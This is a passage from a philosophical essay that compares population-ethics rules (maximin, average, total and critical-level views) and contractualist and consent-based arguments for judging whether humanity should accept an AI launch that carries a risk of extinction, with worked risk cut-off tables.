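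If she also treats never existing as a position, worth 0, it is the worst position. The gamble might leave people in it, but forgoing the gamble also does, because the people who would have been born in a world changed by AI will never live. The two options therefore tie at 0. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of forgoing, because extinction would leave more people unborn. Thomas notes that several ways of extending maximin to cover a chance of non-existence are possible, and that they lead to different rules.

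Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) discuss a milder version called expectational maximin in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. It averages the welfare of the worst-off person who lives in each outcome, weighted by probability. In the example, everyone within each outcome is equally well off, so the result is again 62.4, and a party who follows this rule takes the gamble.

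Maximin is cautious here if it considers only actual lives, but it can then also favor extinction. Suppose one of the 72 billion later people would have a life worth 29. Under this rule, it would be better for humanity to end now, with 8 billion lives worth 30, than to continue. Any real future will contain some very bad lives, so a party who wants to protect humanity should not rely on this form of maximin.

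### What each way of counting costs

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare. It matches the intuition that people should make life better instead of making more of it, but it can favour a tiny, happy population over a large one that is almost as happy. In Thomas's example, one person with a life worth 100 is better than 100 people with lives worth 99. In the AI case, average utilitarianism prefers that the 8 billion people now alive have lives worth 67 and no successors than that 80 billion people have lives worth 66.

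Average utilitarianism can recommend creating miserable people. As *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* points out, if everyone has a life worth −10, adding people with lives worth −9 raises the average.

The average also depends on people whom the choice cannot affect. Suppose 100 billion people have already died, and that a party might turn out to be one of them. If their lives were worth 20 on average, the gamble has an expected average of 38.5, against 37.8 for forgoing it, and she accepts. If their lives were worth 0, the figures are 26.62 and 26.67, and she declines. It is hard to believe that a decision about AI should depend on how good past people's lives were.

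Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so the dead make no difference to the choice. Its best-known difficulty is the repugnant conclusion. If AI could give 80 billion people lives worth 66, the total would be 5,280 billion. A world of 6 trillion people with lives worth 1, which are barely worth living, would total 6,000 billion and so count as better.

Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid this conclusion. Thomas sets out an argument that reaches it in small steps. We start with the 80 billion happy people and add a vast number whose lives are barely worth living, without harming anyone. We then make the happiest people very slightly worse off while raising a much larger number of the others to their new level. This seems to be an improvement, and so does each repetition. After enough steps, nobody has more than a drab life. Thomas compares this to the puzzle about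 removing grains of sand from a heap, where no single grain seems to matter. He suggests that it may be indeterminate which step makes things worse. Other philosophers accept the conclusion and deny that it is repugnant.

Critical-level utilitarianism counts only how far each life is above or below a fixed level c. If c is 10, adding lives worth 1 makes a population worse, however many are added, so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is 0. Raising c makes the loss of future lives less serious and so raises the risk cut-off.

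| Critical level c | Risk cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 60 | 67% |

At a critical level of 30, the cut-off is the same as for the party who is sure to exist and keeps the odds fixed. At 60, it is the same as for the party who gives more weight to outcomes with more people, because lives as good as those under forgoing then add no value, and losing them does not reduce the total. At a 10 per cent risk, the verdict changes at a critical level of only about 3.3, so someone who adopts even a low critical level to avoid the repugnant conclusion may also have to accept the gamble.

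The drawback of a critical level is that it counts adding some lives worth living as bad. If c is 10, adding 21 people with lives worth 5 lowers the total by 105, while adding one person with a life worth −90 lowers it by only 100, so it would be better to create the one person in agony. Thomas finds it close to inconsistent to say that a life worth living is worse *for the person* than never existing. A defender can instead say that the life is good for the person but makes the world worse, which Thomas considers strange but consistent.

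### What the formal results rule out

Harsanyi's theorems cover a fixed population, and several authors have extended his approach to populations that vary. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Thomas start with a ranking of prospects for one individual, including prospects in which she may never exist. They prove that at most one ranking of populations fits both this individual ranking and versions of the three principles behind Thomas's veil. Such a ranking exists if, whenever one prospect is better for the individual than another, it is still better when both are mixed with the same chance of never existing. This condition allows total, critical-level and some average views, so it permits the calculations that gave 59.7 and 65.6. But the rule that gave 62.4, which ranks options by their expected average, violates the principle that two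 options are equally good if each person has the same prospects under both. This is because how much a person's welfare affects the average depends on how many others live alongside her.

Gustafsson and colleagues give a simple example of a problem with expected averages. A fair coin toss determines which of two outcomes occurs. Bob is certain to exist, but Ann is not.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
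| First plan | Ann has 1, Bob has 1 | Bob has 7, Ann never exists |
| Second plan | Ann has 1, Bob has 9 | Bob has 1, Ann never exists |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first plan and of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him. But the expected average is 4 under the first plan and 3 under the second. A party who maximises the expected average would therefore choose the first plan, although it is worse for Bob and better for nobody. A party who follows expectational maximin would also choose the first plan.

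The first plan makes Ann and Bob equal whenever they both exist, so an egalitarian might defend it. But it achieves this equality by denying Bob the 9 without giving Ann anything in return, which removes most of its appeal.

From this principle and a few others, Gustafsson and colleagues derive a more restrictive result. The value of an option must be the sum of how far each person's welfare is above or below a critical level, averaged over outcomes by their probabilities. Another of their principles is that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. The rule that gave 65.6, which divides expected total welfare by expected population, breaks this principle. Suppose one plan gives a single person a life worth 10 if a coin lands heads, and gives 99 people lives worth 1 if it lands tails. A second plan gives 99 people lives worth 9 on heads and one person a life worth 0 on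 tails. The first plan has the higher average however the coin lands, but the rule gives it a value of 1.09 and the second plan 8.91.

These results favour total and critical-level views, but they do not settle whether to take the gamble. The theorem does not fix the critical level c, so a party who accepts every axiom can still set it above or below 3.3. The theorem also allows her to give priority to the worse off. If c is 0 and she takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding, her cut-off falls from 9.5 to about 5 per cent.

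The theorem assumes that populations of different sizes can always be compared, so one way to resist it is to deny this. Gustafsson and colleagues admit that philosophers dispute the assumption, but reply that without it we could not say that preventing severe climate change is better than allowing it, because different people would exist in each case. This is a good reason to want such comparisons, but it does not prove that they are always possible.

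Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, reach a similar formula without a veil. They imagine a social planner ranking possible populations 200 years from now by how many people are in each position, such as a given level of income or health. She must be able to rank every pair of populations, and adding the same group of people to both must not change her ranking. If one population is better than another, enough copies of the better one must outweigh any other difference. She must then rank populations by adding up a number for each person's position, where zero means that adding someone in that position makes no difference.

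Rusonik and Gilboa do not necessarily regard this as an argument for utilitarianism. The assumption about copies implies that giving enough people $1,100 a month instead of $1,000 can make up for someone's death. They think the assumption is less objectionable when extreme outcomes are excluded, but extinction is an extreme outcome. Someone who refuses to weigh extinction against any number of small benefits can therefore accept the rest of their argument and reject the formula.

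### Who shares in the gains

In the example, a larger number of future people barely lowers the risk of extinction that a party who counts them should accept under total utilitarianism. The cut-off falls only from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent as that number grows without limit, because a larger future means more lives improved by success as well as more lives destroyed by extinction.

The cut-off falls much further if later generations do not share in the gains. Suppose success raises the welfare of the 8 billion people now alive to 66, but everyone born later has 60 either way. The cut-off is then about 1 per cent, or about 0.01 per cent with 8 trillion people in all. Those now alive would still accept a 17 per cent risk for their own sake, because their prospects have not changed.

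This helps to explain why Jones finds that caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth. As the discount rate, adjusted for births and deaths, approaches zero, so does the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually make people almost as well off as unlimited wealth could. AI would therefore mainly benefit the next few generations, while extinction would eliminate all future generations.

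Longer life reverses this result, because every later generation would go without the extra years if humanity declined the gamble. In Jones's main calculation, part of the effect comes from population size, because he keeps the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths then make the population grow permanently faster. But the reversal doesn't require this faster growth. His simpler example has a fixed number of births each year, and doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

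Both calculations assume that later generations can get longer lives only if humanity gambles now. If researchers could make the technology safe within a generation, waiting would mean that the 8 billion people now alive miss out on their 6 units each, while everyone later would still have 66. In the 80-billion example, a total utilitarian would then accept a risk of less than 1 per cent to launch now. People now alive would again accept 17 per cent if they considered only themselves.

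### Bostrom's two perspectives

Bostrom has written about the choice both with and without counting future people. His early rule of thumb, maxipok, gave priority to avoiding existential disaster. In 2003 he argued that, in theory, even very long delays in developing technology could be best if they lowered existential risk. That argument was impersonal, meaning it counted everyone who might live in the future. In his 2026 paper, he considers only people who already exist and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

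The two perspectives differ over what makes waiting costly. For people now alive, the cost is that some of them die before the technology arrives. Bostrom's model puts this at one in forty each year, which follows from assuming that people have 40 years left on average, although only about one person in 130 now dies each year. From the impersonal perspective, if the future is long enough, a few decades' delay matters little in itself. The main cost is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which humanity should launch once safety is improving only as fast, in proportion, as other dangers threaten to end the human race. If those dangers carry a yearly risk h, and research reduces the risk from AI at a rate r, the time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

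h/(h + r).

Bostrom's formula for existing people has almost the same form, but with the individual death rate in place of h. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year.

| Main cost of waiting | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| One person in forty dies each year (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 9 years |
| Other dangers carry a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction | 9% | 17 years |
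| Other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |

The impersonal perspective does not always favour a long delay. Bostrom expects the risk from other dangerous technologies to rise, and if AI could protect humanity against them, future generations would also have an interest in getting it sooner. But if the other dangers are small, the two perspectives differ greatly. At the present death rate, more than 1.7 billion people would die between the ninth year and the thirty-eighth. A total utilitarian counts each of those deaths as a loss but would still wait, because launching in the ninth year would carry a 19 per cent risk that no later generation ever exists.

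## Would a choice made behind the veil justify the gamble to those who bear it?

Suppose a party behind the veil would take the gamble, and a company launches the technology on that basis. A healthy woman of 20, who never agreed to the gamble, asks what gives the company the right to risk her life. The reply "you would have agreed if you hadn't known who you were" does not obviously answer her.

### A contract nobody signed

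The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, argued that a hypothetical choice does not bind anyone. A real contract can bind someone even if she misjudged her own interests when she signed it, but Rawls's contract is hypothetical, and Dworkin wrote that such a contract "is no contract at all". In his example, two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have accepted that rule if it had been proposed before the game, but this does not commit him to it now. It only draws attention to the separate point that throwing the hand in is fair and he objects because he has good cards.

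Some hypothetical agreements do not even suggest that much. Dworkin imagines that on Monday he does not know what his painting is worth and would accept $100 for it if asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. But if a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion if he were awake, that helps justify giving him one. The man's imagined consent reflects what he wants at the time, in his real circumstances.

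Most of the people who would bear the AI gamble are awake, unlike the bleeding man, but it is less clear whether they resemble the poker player or the owner of the painting. Suppose again that one person in ten is dying, with 2 years left, that the rest have 50, and that success would give everyone 60. If p is 20 per cent, the gamble gives each person an expected 48 years, and forgoing it gives an average of 45.2. Harsanyi's observer counts every year equally and so goes ahead. When the veil lifts, nine people in ten find that they would have had 50 years without the gamble, rather than an expected 48 with it.

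Those who see good health as luck will say that healthy people should not use it to block a fair rule. Others will say that healthy people's remaining years are their own, and that the observer behind the veil has traded them away without knowing their value, like someone who sells a valuable painting for $100. The veil cannot settle this disagreement, because hiding people's health from them already treats it as luck.

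Dworkin considered the reply that the veil only stops people from bargaining for unfair advantages. He answered that ignorance also changes what is in a person's interest. Before a race, someone may sensibly sell a ticket on a long shot for twice its price, but that does not make it fair to take the ticket from them for that sum when the horse is about to win. If the aim were only to exclude unfair principles, people could exclude them directly and choose among the rest knowing who they were.

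Rawls, whom Dworkin quotes, gave a different defence. He said that the conditions of the original position are ones that "we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to accept. On this reading, the veil tests reasons by helping us work out what follows from views we already hold, such as that being rich should not entitle someone to better laws. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, similarly argues that imagined consent can justify a moral principle without binding anyone as a promise does. Few people think the duty not to harm others needlessly depends on having agreed to it. She thinks the defence can also work for principles that a state enforces, but only on a certain view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' obligations.

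If the veil recorded a contract, a developer could tell the woman of 20 that she was already committed to the gamble. If it is instead a test of reasons, the developer can offer her only an argument for the gamble that does not depend on who benefits, and must answer her if she finds a mistake in it, such as a wrong figure for p. A government could use the same kind of argument to defend permitting the launch or banning it. But a good argument for a policy does not by itself give anyone the authority to impose it, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation is in her patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

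A developer also could not easily appeal to tacit consent, which Stark distinguishes from hypothetical consent. Tacit consent is real consent that people give through their actions, such as accepting the benefits of an arrangement. But people do not accept a risk of extinction by using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

### A good bet and a good justification

In 1982 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon criticised an earlier step in the argument. He argued that whether a principle is acceptable to everyone is a different question from what Harsanyi's observer would choose for herself. Imagining yourself in someone else's place helps correct for bias, but you can't learn what that person could reasonably refuse from which bet you would take.

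Suppose one arrangement has the highest average well-being but leaves a few people in misery, while another leaves nobody nearly as badly off. Harsanyi's observer might well pick the first. The people in misery could still have good grounds for rejecting it, particularly if the average was higher because many others were each slightly better off. Their case would depend on how bad their position was, how much the alternative would improve it and how much anyone else would lose.

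Scanlon made the same complaint about Rawls. Moehler contrasts Harsanyi's impersonal concern with Rawls's reciprocity between separate persons, but Harsanyi and Rawls both have a single chooser pursue her own interests. If she follows maximin, she is still placing a bet, though a more careful one.

In Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The people who might reject them know who they are, and want terms that others can accept too. Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache each. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches, but a contractualist would save her however many there were, because no single person's headache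 compares with her death.

### Complaints about the odds and complaints about the outcome

What counts as a complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) defends judging complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects. Rüger, who opposes him, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of three vaccines.

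| | What it does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child, but paralyses one of each child's legs | None |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | About 1,000, and nobody knows who |
| Vaccine 3 | Restores 999,000 children to full health and does nothing for the rest | 1,000 children whom the doctors can name |

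Frick would choose vaccine 2. Suppose a healthy life would be worth 10 to Ann, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 would then be worth 8 to her, and vaccine 2 would have an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. The doctors can therefore tell each family that they did what was best for their child, given what they knew.

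The ex post view judges complaints by how people actually fare. At least one child is practically certain to die under vaccine 2, and that child has a much stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the doctors should choose vaccine 1. Scanlon first held this view but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

If everyone is alike, Frick's argument supports taking a small risk for a large gain. Suppose each person has 40 years left, and the gamble offers 60 years instead, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who cared only about one person's expected years would accept the gamble on that person's behalf, so nobody has a complaint ex ante. If the technology then proved lethal, each person would lose 40 years, and the good odds would not console them.

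But the gamble differs from vaccine 2, where a million small independent risks make it almost certain that someone will die. With extinction, the chance that anyone dies is the same 1 per cent that each person faces. Rüger thinks that an ex post contractualist should consider how likely such complaints are to arise. On that view, a shared risk is easier to justify than the same risk spread independently over a large population. It is hard to see how a contractualist who ignored this likelihood could permit everyday activities that carry a small risk of death, such as running a bus service.

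When people differ in how long they have left, Frick's approach can justify very large risks. In the earlier example, the dying have 2 years left and the healthy have 50. If p is 50 per cent, the gamble offers everyone an expected 30 years. A dying person would then lose 28 expected years if humanity declined the gamble, and a healthy person would lose 20 if humanity took it. If the strongest single complaint decides, humanity should take the gamble at any risk below about 57 per cent, even if only one person in the world is dying.

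Frick recognised a similar difficulty. He imagines that the money needed to rescue a trapped miner called Jones could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for 100 future miners. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, since none of the others has nearly as strong a claim. With 1,000 future miners, rescuing Jones would mean 20 more expected deaths, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and must be combined with other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life. A 1 per cent risk to 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so the concession would surely apply to a gamble taken for one dying man. Rüger objects that the theory has little use if other principles are brought in whenever it gives a bad answer. This objection is strong for a choice about extinction, because the numbers are always large.

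Rüger's own counterexample involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the hostage in the one weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, where flying glass will leave each occupant with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, and disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante, you should therefore let one person die to spare 25 people a minor harm. Rüger thinks this is just the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid, and that making the boxes opaque should not change the answer.

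Nobody in the extinction gamble is in Zeta's position, because nobody dies so that others can gain. The objection would apply to a launch that was certain to kill a few people, whom nobody could identify in advance, and to cure everyone else.

Frick's defence of unknown risks also applies only if people have made a reasonable effort to investigate those risks. If testing were very expensive, he would let doctors use a vaccine without first identifying the children it would fail, because there are justifiable limits on what people must spend on finding out. With 8 billion lives at stake, a developer would have to do a great deal of research before it could use this defence.

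*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a stricter standard, under which objective risk weakens a complaint but mere ignorance does not. If a system's design already settles whether it will kill everyone, a 5 per cent estimate reflects only the developers' uncertainty. If the system is in fact lethal, everyone would have a complaint of nearly full strength. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. A family that spent ten years expecting the end of the world would then have some complaint even if the technology turned out well.

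### When nobody is left to complain

A lack of complaints afterwards would not show that a developer was right to take the gamble. There may be none whatever happens, because if the technology proves lethal, nobody will be left to complain, and if it succeeds, most people will be glad. A drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers even if he gets home without hitting anyone, and someone who murders a hermit wrongs him even if nobody else ever finds out. A complaint in Scanlon's sense is a reason a person has, whether or not she lives to state it. His model therefore covers the 8 billion people the gamble might kill, though they can object only beforehand.

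Compensation does not help them either. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often invoke it to justify risky but useful activities, and argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims should receive it. Drivers can insure themselves and pay the people they injure, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

The model is much less useful for people who would never be born. Contractualists do not accept impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle, so they cannot reject one just because a long human future would be good. Finneron-Burns argues that someone who never exists bears no burden and so has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Drawing on Parfit's view that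 a happy life can be good for the person who lives it, they argue that failing to create someone denies her a benefit.

Finneron-Burns worries that if possible people had claims to exist, almost everything we do would be wrong, because nearly any act prevents someone from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these claims need not be equivalent to those of existing people. But even if the claims were strong, contractualists would still compare them one at a time. The loss of 72 billion future lives would then count for no more than the loss of one, which is far from how most people who worry about future generations see it.

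### Asking people

Volunteers in veil-of-ignorance experiments made real choices, but there were only a few thousand of them and the stakes were small. Häggström thinks the people at risk from AI should have a real say. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift and asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver would have given them a choice. Häggström observed in 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had consulted few or none of the world's 8 billion people before the company's next release.

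Häggström does not think medical informed consent can simply be extended to such projects. Giving every person a veto would prevent any project that affected many people, and would stop the technological progress that has made societies rich. Anything less than a veto would leave some people bearing risks they had refused. He still thinks it unjust for companies to proceed without democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

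A majority can't consent for everyone else, and a ten-year-old has no vote. A majority vote can also harm people who are dying. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, nine people in ten would vote against the gamble if they considered only their own expected years, and their vote would deprive the tenth, who is dying, of 46 expected years.

The objection about consent also applies to not building superintelligence. Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it by remarking that everyone also dies if nobody does. A man with motor neurone disease has not agreed to forgo a cure. If each course of action needed the consent of everyone it might harm, humanity could neither launch the technology nor decline to, but it must do one or the other.

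The two courses may still need different degrees of consent. A dying patient can try a dangerous drug while risking only her own life, but she cannot take the AI gamble without making everyone else take it too. If her only hope were a trial that put an unwilling neighbour at a 1 per cent risk of death, most people would say the doctors must not run it, and nobody would say the neighbour had killed her by refusing.

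A supporter of the gamble can fairly object that a ban stops willing researchers from looking for a cure, which is closer to blocking an ambulance than to failing to call one. Those who block an ambulance owe the patient a good reason. But this ambulance might have to drive through a crowd, and the danger to the crowd may be a good enough reason, depending on how great it is and whether there is another road.

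People could also give real consent in advance. Stark points out that someone who agrees to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired has actually consented, although the situation is hypothetical. Voters could similarly approve a launch on the condition that independent researchers estimate the risk to be below a stated level and that everyone would have access to the cures. Those who were outvoted would still bear the risk, but they would have had a chance to argue against it while they could still change the outcome.

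### What a veil argument would need

If a choice behind the veil provides reasons for the gamble rather than consent to it, a developer cannot use that choice to override the 20-year-old woman when she rejects the veil's assumptions. Suppose the developer says that a party who is sure to exist and maximizes expected utility would accept the gamble. She can reply that a more cautious rule, or a veil that includes people who may never live, gives the opposite result. Her objection would be much weaker if every reasonable rule, applied to every reasonable choice of who is behind the veil, gave the same result.

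The earlier example, with 8 billion people now and 72 billion later, shows how demanding this is. The table gives the risk cut-off for expected utility and for two cautious rules that Buchak's approach allows. The second of these cautious rules is close to the limit of what she thinks reasonable.

| Rule | The party is sure to exist | The party may never exist, which counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 17% | 9.5% |
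| Risk function x² | 9% | 5% |
| Risk function x<sup>2.58</sup> | 7% | 4% |

All six calculations favour the gamble at a 3 per cent risk of extinction and oppose it at 20 per cent. At 8 per cent, three favour it and three oppose it, so a developer could pick whichever calculation suited it. Other versions would widen the disagreement, since worst-case maximin rules out any risk, while a party who gives more weight to outcomes with more people accepts a risk of up to 67 per cent.

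The agreement also depends on an assumption in all six calculations that everyone born after a successful launch would share in the gains. If only people now alive would gain, the expected-utility cut-off for a party who may never exist falls to about 1 per cent, and the agreement at 3 per cent disappears.
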